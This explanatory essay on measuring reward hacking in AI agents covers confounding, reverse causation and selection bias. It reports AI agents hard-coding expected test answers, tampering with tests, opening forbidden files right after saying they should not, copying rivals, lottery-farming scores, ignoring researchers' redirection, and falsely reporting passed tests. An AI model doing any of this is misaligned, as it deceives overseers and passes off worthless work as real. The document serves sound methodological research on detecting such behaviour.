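*EvilGenie*, the programming benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, contains both kinds. Its 154 problems all come from the "hard" category of an existing collection, and the researchers classed nine of them as *ambiguous* because the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. In one, the program receives a number N and must find a pair of numbers that meets a given condition. When N is 1, any pair (A, 1) is correct if A is a positive whole number, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). A program that solves the problem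 as stated has almost no chance of producing that pair, but an agent can read the expected answer in the test file and copy it into its code.

Gabor and colleagues ran three coding agents on every problem and reported whether each run passed the visible tests. Adding up the results for the three agents gives the following hack rates:

| Problems | Runs that passed the visible tests | Runs that failed them |
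|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 3 of 276 (1.1%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| Ambiguous | 8 of 13 (62%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| All | 11 of 289 (3.8%) | 3 of 173 (1.7%) |

In the bottom row, passing runs contain hacks about twice as often as failing ones. This difference comes from nine problems that account for 27 of the 462 runs. On the other 145 problems, the two rates are almost the same.

The numbers are too small to estimate the usual size of the effect of defective tests. The choice of ambiguous problems may also have exaggerated the effect. An AI model picked out seven of them, and the researchers added two more while reviewing runs by hand. They reviewed mainly runs that showed signs of hacking, so they may have noticed those two problems because of the hacks.

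It is also debatable whether all of these runs contain hacks. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might reasonably hard-code the expected answer when the rest of its program is correct. Agents may be more willing to do this than to endorse a wrong answer. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 hard-coded tests in 44% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 33%. On similar problems in *ImpossibleBench*, where the altered tests demand wrong answers, the rates were about 0% and 5%.

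Measuring difficulty by pass rates groups hard tasks with defective ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* has this weakness to some degree, because it counts tasks that no model solved as hard. It reduced the risk by using a version of the underlying benchmark in which 28 tasks had been revised after users reviewed it. When hard and defective tasks are mixed, the defective ones make the link between scores and hacking more positive, so it is impossible to tell how much of that link would remain if the tests were sound.

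### A reversal in rubric scores

Mahmoud and colleagues found a pattern like the one in the worked example while training a model to answer medical questions. For 200 prompts and eight checkpoints (versions of the model saved at intervals during training), they measured how much of the rubric each answer satisfied, how many factual claims it made, and how many of those claims were incorrect.

Across all the prompts and checkpoints pooled together, answers that satisfied more of the rubric seemed to have about the same number of incorrect claims or fewer. The paper attributes this to Simpson's paradox, because hard prompts lead to both lower rubric scores and more errors. It gives no correlation coefficient for the pooled result, so it isn't clear whether the raw correlation was negative or absent, or how much the adjustment changed it.

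To remove differences between prompts, they subtracted each prompt's own average from its values:

x̃ᵢₜ = xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ

Here xᵢₜ is the value for prompt i at checkpoint t, such as its rubric score, and x̄ᵢ is the average of that value over all the checkpoints. They did the same for the number of claims and then correlated the results. Statisticians call this method *fixed effects*. A made-up example with two prompts shows how it works:

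| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt: rubric satisfied | 60% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Easy prompt: incorrect claims | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hard prompt: rubric satisfied | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Hard prompt: incorrect claims | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Across all six answers, the correlation between rubric satisfaction and incorrect claims is −0.71, because the easy prompt's answers all have higher satisfaction and fewer errors than the hard prompt's. Once each prompt's mean is subtracted, both prompts have satisfaction values of −10, 0 and +10 and error values of −1, 0 and +1, and the correlation is +1.

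The real correlations were much weaker. Mahmoud and colleagues report them separately for two kinds of criteria. Presence-based criteria, which carry 90.2% of the rubric weight, reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Absence-based criteria, which carry 8.6%, reward an answer for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The last row of the table covers 200 prompts and 11 checkpoints on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions and rubrics.

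| Rubric satisfaction | Correlation with total claims | Correlation with incorrect claims | Correlation with error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | +0.420 | +0.183 | −0.027 |
| Presence | +0.439 | +0.204 | −0.008 |
| Absence | +0.004 | −0.078 | −0.122 |
| HealthBench, all criteria | +0.153 | +0.041 | −0.038 |

Within a prompt, answers that satisfied more of the rubric tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the link is modest. The correlation is 0.183, so rubric satisfaction accounts for about 3% of the variation in incorrect claims within prompts. On HealthBench, the correlation is close to zero.

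Subtracting the averages removes every stable difference between prompts, including topic, rubric length and question breadth. The change in the correlation therefore shows that some stable difference between prompts distorted the pooled comparison, but not that the difference was difficulty. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a separate measure of how hard each prompt is.

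### Longer answers and more mistakes

In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, answers that satisfied more of the rubric made more claims, and the share of incorrect claims hardly changed. This suggests that these answers contained more mistakes because they made more claims. For example, an answer with 20 claims, two of them wrong, has twice as many errors as an answer with 10 claims and one error, but 10% of the claims are wrong in both.

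The total number of claims could account for the whole link between rubric satisfaction and incorrect claims. If total and incorrect claims have a within-prompt correlation of at least about 0.44 (0.183 / 0.420), adjusting linearly for the total leaves no positive link. A correlation that high seems likely, since incorrect claims are part of the total and each additional claim is another chance to be wrong.

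Whether to adjust for the number of claims depends on the research question. A patient who reads the longer answer still encounters more false statements. And if the model has learned to pad its answers because padding satisfies more criteria, the extra length may itself be the hack, and the adjustment would remove the behaviour the researcher wants to detect. But if the extra claims are relevant and useful, a few more errors may be an ordinary consequence of a fuller answer.

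An incorrect claim is also not necessarily a hack, and an answer can gain undeserved credit for material that is true but irrelevant. The rubric score in this analysis does not seem to come from the grader used in training. In a related comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues use the share of judges who marked each criterion as met. If the correlations use the same measure, they leave out the credit that only the training grader would have given, which is where many successful hacks would appear. The results show that differences between prompts can obscure a link between scores and errors, but not that they can obscure a link between scores and hacks.

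### Trends that all prompts share

Subtracting each prompt's average does not remove changes that affect all prompts during training. In the made-up example, rubric satisfaction rises by 10 points and the number of incorrect claims rises by one at each checkpoint for both prompts. The perfect correlation could arise because satisfying the rubric leads to errors, or equally because training raised both for unrelated reasons.

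Shared trends were large in Mahmoud and colleagues' data, where the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. These trends appear to affect the correlations. Some criteria require a safety disclaimer, such as advice to consult a doctor, and the share of these criteria that answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4% during training. Within prompts, meeting these criteria had a correlation of +0.185 with incorrect claims, almost the same as the +0.188 for criteria that require facts. Advice to see a doctor is unlikely to introduce false medical claims, so a more likely explanation is that, as training went on, the model both added more disclaimers and wrote longer answers with more claims.

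*Checkpoint effects* would remove the shared trend. For each value, the researcher also subtracts the average over all prompts at that checkpoint, x̄ₜ, and adds back the overall average, x̄, which would otherwise be subtracted twice:

xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ − x̄ₜ + x̄

For the easy prompt at the third checkpoint in the example, this gives 80 − 70 − 60 + 50 = 0. Every other value in the table also becomes zero, so nothing remains to correlate, which shows that the correlation of +1 came entirely from the trend. In real data, prompts change at different rates, so some variation would remain. The researcher could then check whether prompts with an unusually large rise in rubric satisfaction also had an unusually large rise in incorrect claims.

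Checkpoint effects remove changes that affect all prompts. This helps when comparing outputs on the same task, but if the aim is to learn whether optimisation pressure causes hacking, those changes may be the effect itself. Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations combine the two questions because their data have only one observation for each prompt at each checkpoint, so all the variation within a prompt is between checkpoints.

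Checkpoint effects would also not control for trends that differ between prompts. During training, answers to broad questions may get longer faster than answers to narrow ones, and so gain both rubric points and errors faster. Scores and errors would then still be correlated even if no answer contained a hack.

Another study shows how much a shared trend can matter, although it concerns complexity instead of errors or hacks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train faults such as deception out of language models. For each fault, a team of five agents spent up to 48 hours testing one method after another and sharing their results. An AI model then rated the complexity of each of the 1,601 proposed methods from 1 to 100.

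Overall, more complex methods scored higher. But the agents' methods became both more complex and more effective during a run. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage, the correlation weakened or reversed. Someone who looked only at the overall correlation might have told the agents to make their methods more complex, with little reason to expect better results.

Time raised the overall correlation in that study, whereas difficulty lowered it in the worked example. Both can affect the same data and partly cancel out, so correcting for only one can move an estimate further from the truth. In the two-prompt example, the raw correlation is −0.71. Subtracting the prompt averages changes it to +1, but also removing the shared trend leaves no evidence of a link.

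## When low scores lead to reward hacking

Comparing outputs on the same task removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the score or the hack came first. An agent may hack because it has just received a low score, and the hack then leads to a new score. A researcher who sees only the finished work may miss this reverse causation and conclude that hacking leads to poor results.

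### One failed attempt and what follows

Suppose 100 agents attempt the same task.

1. Every agent makes an honest attempt. 60 pass and stop.
2. The other 40 learn that they have failed.
3. Of these, 20 hack and 20 try again honestly.
4. The grader scores the second attempts. 8 of the hacking agents pass, as do 4 of the honest ones.

| | Final passes | Final failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
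| Passed honestly at once | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Failed, then hacked | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Failed, then tried again honestly | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| All | 72 | 28 | 72% |

Hacks occur in 8 of the 72 final passes (11%) and 12 of the 28 final failures (43%), so higher scores go with less hacking. Yet among the agents that failed at first, hacking doubles the pass rate, from 20% to 40%. The two results differ because the other 60 agents passed on their first try. They had no reason to hack, and they raise the honest agents' overall pass rate to 80% (64 of 80).

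The result also depends on which score the researcher records. If it is each agent's first score, none of the passing agents hacked and half of the failing ones did. If every submission counts separately, hacks occur in 11% of the 72 passes and 18% of the 68 failures.

Even among agents that first failed, the comparison is fair only if those that hacked were as likely to pass by honest means as those that stayed honest. Agents may be more likely to hack when they are far from a solution. If the 20 hacking agents would have passed only 5% of the time by honest means, hacking raised their pass rate by 35 percentage points, rather than the 20 estimated from the comparison. The comparison could also overstate the effect of hacking, because an agent skilled enough to find a hack may have had a better chance of passing honestly.

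### Hacks that follow failure

Records of agents' work often show honest effort first and hacking later. In *Coding or Cheating?*, coding agents made three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. They typically began honestly and looked for a leaked answer once they were stuck. They searched the project's recorded history for the official fix, then the hidden storage behind that history, and finally the rest of the computer. There was no answer to find, and each failed search could lead to a more drastic one. The agents could read the code but not change it, so their own lack of progress probably set off the search, rather than a low score from a grader.

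*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, includes a case where the agent did get a verdict on each attempt. The task tested whether Claude Opus 5 could design a protein that binds to a target. A log file gave the location of a colleague's designs. After an automatic check rejected seven of its own designs, the agent searched for the colleague's file. It wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look, then opened the file with its next command.

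Seeing an agent fail before it hacks is weak evidence that failure causes hacking. An agent that tries honest methods first will always have failed before it hacks, because it would have stopped if it had succeeded.

Feedback can lead to hacking without further training. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on models that revise their code over several turns, calls this *in-context reward hacking*. The researchers gave models faulty test cases as feedback, and even recent models often hacked in response. The models could change only their own code, not the tests.

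Past hacking may also lead to more hacking. Roth, Samanta and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games and access to a file containing the answer. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always hacked again. Part of this may be habit, and part is that the model has already found the file. Some runs may also be more prone to hacking from the start, which would produce the same pattern even if one hack had no effect on the next.

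Threatening agents with worse consequences for failure does not always increase hacking. In another experiment, Roth, Samanta and colleagues told some agents only to win, others that they would be punished for losing, and others that they would be replaced if they failed. The hack rate barely changed, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under the stronger threats. A threat of punishment differs from a low score, though, because the agent has not yet failed at anything.

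### An internal sign that a task is going badly

*Breaking Bad* looks for a link between failure and hacking in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model uses to represent text. Researchers can compare the activations for two kinds of text to find a *direction*, a pattern that is stronger in one kind than in the other. They can then measure how strongly that pattern appears in new text.

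To find a direction for a task going badly, the researchers had three models write short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup. In some stories the work advances as expected. In others, attempts fail and old problems return. The instructions told the models not to name the state of the task or mention emotions, and none of the stories involved hacking. The direction is a difference between two averages:

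task badness = average activations in "going badly" stories − average activations in "going well" stories

The researchers also removed patterns common in neutral conversations. This matters because a direction built from examples of cheating might detect only the cheating itself, not what comes before it.

The method comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who found that emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affect how often it reward hacks. According to The Decoder, strengthening the "desperate" representation increased hacking, and strengthening the "calm" one reduced it.

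The researchers showed each model a failed test result, followed by a sentence giving the number of failures so far and the number of seconds the test had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but did not rise comparably with the number of seconds. The direction therefore responds to reported failure, not just to larger numbers.

They then looked at Qwen3.6-27B on *ImpossibleBench*, where contradictory tests make it impossible to pass honestly. They compared 48 runs in which the model tampered with the tests with 48 in which it did not. Over the ten turns before the first tampering, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In the other runs, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over a matching period. The two groups began to diverge about five turns before the first tampering.

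No particular level of task badness predicted a hack. In 73% of the runs without a hack, task badness at some point reached the level at which the other runs hacked. The recent rise in task badness was a better predictor. In a random pair of one hacking run and one non-hacking run, the rise is larger in the hacking run 77% of the time.

After a hack, task badness fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, but it stayed at 5.6% in runs that kept failing. This fits a loop in which failure builds up, the agent hacks, and the hack removes the sign of failure. However, the rise before the hack might partly reflect the model's growing belief that the tests are broken, or its first thoughts about editing them. In that case, the rise would be an early part of the hack and not its cause.

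### What happens when researchers change the direction

The researchers tested for a causal effect using *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations while the model works. A dose of −0.25 subtracts the direction, scaled to a quarter of the overall size of the activations.

On one task, the unsteered Qwen model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the direction lowered the rate to 83% at a steering strength of −0.125, 39% at −0.25, 10% at −0.375 and zero at −0.5. On a second task, the unsteered model cheated in 41% of runs, and adding the direction raised the rate to 75% at +0.125 and 87% at +0.25.

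Other directions had weaker effects at −0.25 on the first task:

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Hard but progressing | 77% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |

A random direction made no difference. Nostalgia has no obvious connection with failure, so its 14-point effect suggests that some of the reduction may come from disturbing the model rather than from task badness in particular.

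With steering at −0.25, the model still identified the contradiction between the tests, but it tried honest fixes for longer. In runs with a hack, the first one typically came at turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. Each run had a limit on submissions, so some of the fall from 97% to 39% may be due to runs ending before the model would have hacked.

The results at stronger doses are harder to interpret. At −0.5 the model never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, sometimes right after a message that the test had failed. If it thought it had already succeeded, it had no reason to cheat. The model still solved an ordinary version of the task in all 20 attempts, so a normal test of ability would have missed the problem.

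Results for the other two models were mixed. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B programming problems that could be solved honestly, along with a forbidden function that returns the answer. Task badness was higher in hacking runs than in successful honest runs, but it was just as high in honest runs that failed. It therefore tracked failure but did not predict which failing runs would hack.

Subtracting the task badness direction in GPT-OSS-20B reduced hacking from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase hacking. One of two random directions reduced hacking further, to 1 in 146 runs (0.7%), apparently because the model reasoned for much longer and solved more problems honestly. Under a rule they had set in advance, the researchers therefore could not attribute the reduction to task badness specifically.

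Steering Gemma-4-31B at −0.12 lowered its cheating rate on *ImpossibleBench* from 42% to 20%, and steering it at +0.06 raised the rate to 56%. Steering made no clear difference on a business task from *CheatBench*, in which a reviewer keeps rejecting the agent's work and the agent can open a competitor's document. Most of the agents that cheated opened the document after at most one rejection. The instructions did not explicitly forbid opening it, and the researchers suggest that task badness matters only when a model knows it is breaking a rule.

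The Qwen steering results also come from only two tasks, both with contradictory tests. On such tasks an agent must either hack or fail, so a tendency to give up on honest work shows up as hacking. On an ordinary hard task, an agent that gives up might instead report its failure honestly or submit a simpler solution that earns partial credit.

### From steering to low scores

*Breaking Bad* provides evidence that reports of repeated failure raise task badness, an internal state linked to failure. It also provides separate evidence that large artificial changes in task badness, made by steering, alter how often a model hacks. The steering results don't show what happens when an agent sees a low score. For low scores to cause hacking in this way, they must raise task badness enough to affect the hack rate.

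The natural rise before a hack in Qwen was about 2.3% of the size of the activations, roughly a tenth of the +0.25 dose. On the second task, a dose of +0.125 raised cheating by 34 percentage points, so if effects are proportional to dose, a 2.3% rise would add about 6 points. The smallest dose on the first task gives an estimate of about 3 points. These estimates are rough because nobody has tested whether such small doses have proportional effects, and steering one layer may understate the influence of a state spread over many layers.

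Besides changing a model's internal state, a low score gives the agent evidence that its current approach isn't working and that there are points left to gain. An accompanying error message may help the agent find an honest solution or reveal how the grader works. A low score could therefore increase hacking in one setting and reduce it in another. Steering doesn't change this information, so a direct test would have to vary the score itself, for example by randomising the score shown to the agent.

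### Three automated research projects

Longer projects give agents many chances to react to their scores. In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three projects in which teams of four to six Claude agents did research on their own. An agent could submit a finding at any time. The system scored it on data or criteria hidden from the agents and posted the result on a leaderboard. Agents could also read each other's submissions. A run usually lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

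The first project was to teach a model groups of related concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in a missing one. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the public measure and optimised directly against the held-out one. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. Resubmitting nearly the same work in the hope that noise will raise its score is called *lottery-farming*.

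In the second project, agents trained a model to have a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and tried to make it survive further training. Their submissions reached the maximum score almost immediately. The agents then designed harder tests for themselves and used them to find a method that worked. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of the three runs, and a repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way. The researchers attribute the success to the agents having no more points to gain, which let them turn to the purpose of the task.

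The third project asked for a blog post arguing that Claude had spread its own opinions among AI safety researchers. An AI judge scored each version. The agents soon worked out how the judge graded and concluded that its scores were noisy. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, and all the agents were resubmitting nearly the same text in the hope of a lucky high score. Arcadia Impact's researchers stepped in and asked for better research, but the agents mostly kept to their original instruction to maximise the score.

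In a repeat of this project, one agent restarted with an empty memory. It stopped resubmitting its rivals' work and began collecting data from an online forum about AI alignment. It then lost first place on the leaderboard and immediately went back to chasing the score. An agent can lose first place without its own work getting worse, so on a leaderboard a rival's success might prompt hacking in the same way as a low score.

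Lottery-farming is a clear case in which low scores can lead to more hacks, because each low score prompts the agent to resubmit. Suppose noise gives an unchanged piece of work a one-in-ten chance of taking first place, and an agent resubmits it until it does. The agent needs ten submissions on average, and all but the last fall short. A researcher who looked at every submission would find lottery-farming mostly among the lower scores, even though the agent ends up in first place.

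These are case studies without controls. The project with the saturated score had a different subject and measure of success from the others, and nobody ran it with a score that left room for improvement. Its agents may have done better research because the topic suited them. The repeat of the blog-post project changed the model, the number of agents and the length of the run, and left out the researchers' interventions. Similar behaviour in both runs suggests it wasn't a fluke, but the comparison can't isolate a cause. Arcadia Impact also notes that assigning the conclusion in advance may have suggested to the agents that misrepresentation was acceptable. The agent that lost first place is a single case, and nobody knows what it would have done if it had stayed in first.

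Much of the evidence comes from asking agents about their aims. The researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and questioned the copy, so the original could continue undisturbed. An AI judge then rated how much the agent was pursuing the task's purpose and how much it was only pursuing the score. Arcadia Impact found the answers surprisingly useful but acknowledged that the model could lie. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. For example, asking an agent whether it would behave differently without competition suggests to the agent that competition may be a problem.

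An agent's actions can differ from its stated aims even when nobody is asking about them, as when the *CheatBench* agent opened a file just after writing that it shouldn't. The record of submissions is stronger evidence, because researchers can count near-duplicates without relying on what an agent says about them. Arcadia Impact found the misconduct in the first project by looking at moments when the ratings dropped, so it was less likely to notice agents that gave reassuring answers while hacking.

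### When an earlier score is both a result and a cause

One remedy for reverse causation is to compare agents that had the same earlier score. This works in the example of 100 agents because no agent had hacked before the first score. In a longer run, an earlier score may result from a hack, and it can also influence whether the agent hacks again. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when a treatment changes over time. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of zidovudine, an HIV drug. A patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, helps predict whether the patient will receive the drug and how long they will live, but earlier doses also affect the count.

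In a made-up example with two steps, 200 agents work on the same task. At the first step, 100 of them, chosen at random, hack. Each agent then sees a high or low interim score and decides whether to hack at the second step. The last two columns show how many agents pass in the end.

| First step | Interim score | Agents | Passes if they hack at the second step | Passes if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
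| Hack | High | 80 | 16 of 20 | 36 of 60 |
| Hack | Low | 20 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Honest | High | 40 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Honest | Low | 60 | 18 of 45 | 3 of 15 |

If we ignore the interim score, hacking at the second step seems useless. Of the 90 agents that hack then, 48 pass, and of the 110 that don't, 58 pass, so both rates are 53%. But within every row, hacking at the second step raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points. The overall comparison hides this because three-quarters of the agents with a low interim score hack then, compared with a quarter of those with a high one.

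The researcher therefore needs to take the interim score into account. An ordinary regression does this by comparing agents with the same interim score. It gives the right effect for the second hack but none for the first, because agents with the same interim score and the same second choice pass equally often whether or not they hacked at the first step. Yet the first hack does help, because it raises the share of agents with a high interim score from 40% to 80%, and those agents are more likely to pass in the end. The regression leaves out this effect because it holds the interim score fixed.

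*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes this problem and a second one, *collider bias*. Suppose more able agents get higher scores at both steps. An honest agent with a high interim score probably earned it through ability, but a hacking agent with the same score may be less able. The hacking agents will tend to do worse later because they are less able, and the regression will wrongly attribute this to the first hack. Measuring the scores better does not solve this. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) point out in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* that researchers need special methods even if they have measured every confounder accurately.

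The epidemiologist James Robins developed a family of such methods, known as *g-methods*. The *g-formula* calculates what would happen if every agent followed the same plan. For each possible interim score, it multiplies the share of agents that would get that score after the planned first step by their pass rate after the planned second step, and then adds the results:

- **Hack at both steps:** 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%
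- **Stay honest at both steps:** 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%

Hacking at both steps therefore raises the pass rate by 36 percentage points. Adding the regression's two effects, 0 and 20 points, would give only 20. The g-formula includes the first hack's effect on the interim score, which the regression leaves out.

*Inverse probability weighting* gives more weight to agents that made an unusual choice for their situation. A quarter of agents with a low interim score stay honest at the second step, so each of those honest agents counts four times. Three-quarters of agents with a high interim score stay honest, so each of those counts 4/3 times. Among agents that were honest throughout, the 15 with low interim scores count as 60 and the 30 with high ones as 40, which restores the mix of scores from before the second decision. Their weighted pass rate is 36%, the same as before. A third method,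 *g-estimation*, models the effect of each decision given everything that happened before it.

These methods need a timestamped record of each run, including:

- every score, and the time when the agent saw it;
- every attempted hack, whether or not it succeeded;
- what else the agent knew before each decision, such as error messages, the number of attempts left and its position on a leaderboard;
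- a saved copy of each submission, so that researchers can give it a reference score later.

This analysis requires the scores that came before the hack, so a file with only the final score and a label for hacking isn't enough.

The methods also assume that the record contains everything that affects both the decision to hack and the later score, which even a complete log doesn't guarantee. An agent may privately judge that it is close to an honest solution, or have an internal state like task badness that no log of its actions captures. If either affects both the decision and the score, the estimate will be wrong.

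Agents with the same history must also sometimes hack and sometimes not. In the Wordle games, models that had hacked once almost always did so again, so there would be few cases in which an agent hacks once and then returns to honest work. Inverse probability weighting would give those cases very large weights, and the estimate could change greatly if just one of them had turned out differently.

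## How selecting work by its score distorts the comparison

Reading the full record of a run takes time, so auditors often examine only the runs that passed or the entries at the top of a leaderboard. Choosing work by its score changes the mix of agents and tasks in the sample. Hacking can then look more or less common than it is, and it can seem linked to low ability even when the two are unrelated.

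### Two ways to pass

Suppose 1,000 agents attempt a task that half of them can solve. The hack rate is 20% both among agents that can solve it and among those that can't. An agent passes if it can solve the task, hacks, or both.

| | Hacked | Did not hack | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able, passed | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Unable, passed | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Unable, failed | 0 | 400 | 0% |

An auditor who sees only the 600 passes finds that 20% of the able agents hacked and all of the unable ones did. The correlation between ability and hacking is −0.63 among the passes but zero among all 1,000 agents. An agent can pass only by being able or by hacking, so any unable agent that passed must have hacked. This is the same collider bias that distorts comparisons between agents with equal interim scores. Statisticians also call it Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital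 data in 1946.

The 100% figure doesn't measure how often unable agents hack. They can pass only by hacking, so the rate among those that pass would be 100% even if just one of the 500 had hacked. Once the auditor adds the 400 that failed, the hack rate among unable agents is 100 in 500, the same as among able ones.

The link among passes is still useful to someone who has to rely on passing work. If a solution passed its tests and then performs badly in use, a hack is a likely explanation. But the link doesn't show why agents hack. In this example, making agents more able would leave the hack rate at 20%, though a developer might wrongly conclude from the link that it would reduce hacking.

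Scores with many possible values have the same problem. If there is no noise in the equation S = Q + E + noise, quality and hacking credit must add up to 80 for every output that scored exactly 80, so each extra point of credit means one less point of quality. Among these outputs, the correlation is perfectly negative even if quality and credit are unrelated in the full collection. Selecting every output above a cut-off usually produces a weaker version of the same effect.

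### How far passing work differs from all work

In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) derive a formula for the size of the distortion while studying a different subject, whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They change an intermediate value in an arithmetic problem and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Some researchers analyse only problems that the model originally answered correctly, and the formula gives how far this restriction shifts the result.

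Their formula also works for hacking. Let H be 1 for a run that contains a hack and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 for a run that passes and 0 otherwise. Then

hack rate among passes − hack rate in all work = Cov(H, C) / P(pass)

This follows from the definitions and needs no assumptions. Now suppose that difficulty, D, is the only common cause of hacking and passing, and that a hack doesn't itself change the chance of passing. The difference becomes

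Cov(h(D), p(D)) / P(pass)

where h(D) is the hack rate and p(D) the pass rate at difficulty D.

For example, suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Agents pass 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and they hack in 10% of the easy runs and 40% of the hard ones.

- The overall pass rate is 50% and the overall hack rate is 25%.
- The product of the hack rate and the pass rate is 0.08 at both levels (0.1 × 0.8 and 0.4 × 0.2), so the covariance is 0.08 − 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.045.
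- Dividing by the pass rate of 0.5 gives −0.09.

Hacks therefore occur in 16% of passes, compared with 25% of all work and 34% of failures. An auditor who looked only at passes would underestimate the overall hacking rate by more than a third.

The assumption that hacks don't affect passing is unrealistic for hacks that work. When hacks help runs pass, the average covariance within difficulty levels has to be added to the covariance between levels. If the overall rates stay the same, but hacked runs pass 98% of the time on easy tasks and 38% on hard ones, while honest runs pass 78% and 8% of the time, then 25% of passes contain hacks, the same as in all work. The positive covariance within levels cancels the negative covariance between them.

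Adjusting for difficulty may correct only part of the distortion. In Pan and Pan's largest run, GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of 1,000 problems correctly. Its answer changed as it should in 50.7% of all problems and in 58.1% of those it had answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of operations they could edit, and differences in that number accounted for 3.1 of these points. The other 4.2 had no identified cause. The gap was positive for all four models that made mistakes, but individually statistically significant for only two.

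Pan and Pan recommend using all the runs whenever researchers can measure the outcome in all of them. This is often possible for hacking, because the record of a failed run can show a hack just as well as the record of a successful one.

### The best of many noisy scores

Selecting the highest-scoring submission also selects for lucky grading noise. Suppose an agent makes ten submissions of equal quality, and the grading noise is independent and normally distributed. Each submission has about a 16% chance of scoring more than one standard deviation above the mean. The best score stays below that threshold only if all ten scores do, which has a probability of about 0.84^10, or 18%, so the best of ten has about an 82% chance of exceeding it.

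The best of ten scores is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018), a paper on comparing machine-learning systems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves more generally that whenever independent scores from the same distribution vary at all, the highest overstates a typical score.

Lottery-farming exploits this selection effect by resubmitting unchanged work and keeping the best score. If the noise in scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten submissions is expected to score about 3.1 points more than the work deserves. The first five submissions raise the expected best score by 1.16 standard deviations, and the next five add only 0.38. An organiser can remove the advantage by scoring the winning entry once more and reporting only the new score.

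A benchmark's tasks may also happen to suit one model. An agent can't exploit this kind of luck by resubmitting, because it stays the same across submissions, but it still affects which model ranks first.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly resampled the tasks of 14 benchmarks and ranked the models again each time. They estimated that luck added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to a benchmark's top score. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, of which luck contributed an estimated 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Scores at the bottom of a leaderboard tend to be too low instead.

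Xu and colleagues tested their correction by ranking the models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

Chen and colleagues, whose agents searched for ways to train faults out of language models, acknowledge the same bias in their results. The best score for each fault is the highest of roughly 150, so it is probably too high. Trying 150 different methods is ordinary research, but it inflates the top score, as does lottery-farming, where an agent submits the same method 150 times. An auditor needs the history of submissions as well as the winning one to tell the two apart.

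Luck can also affect the work itself. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that judge a research idea by how well a program based on it performs. On 31 classification tasks, programs selected for their scores beat fresh programs built from the same idea by 0.38 or 0.45 accuracy points, depending on how the agents worked. The estimates are imprecise, with intervals that start below 0.1. In a narrower analysis, leaving out one task reduced one of the advantages from 0.33 points to 0.01. The selected program may really be better than the fresh ones, in which case its score overstates the quality of the idea but not of the program.

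### Why the top of a leaderboard can differ from the rest

Hacks can be rare overall but common among the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose 980 honest outputs have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Another 20 outputs each contain a hack that adds 20 points to a score drawn from the same distribution. About 12 of the 1,000 outputs score above 75, and about six of these contain hacks. An auditor who checks the top dozen finds a hack rate of about 50%, whereas one who checks a random sample finds about 2%.

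If the same 20 hacks instead occur in poor work that would have averaged 30 without them, the hacked outputs average 50, and usually none scores above 75.

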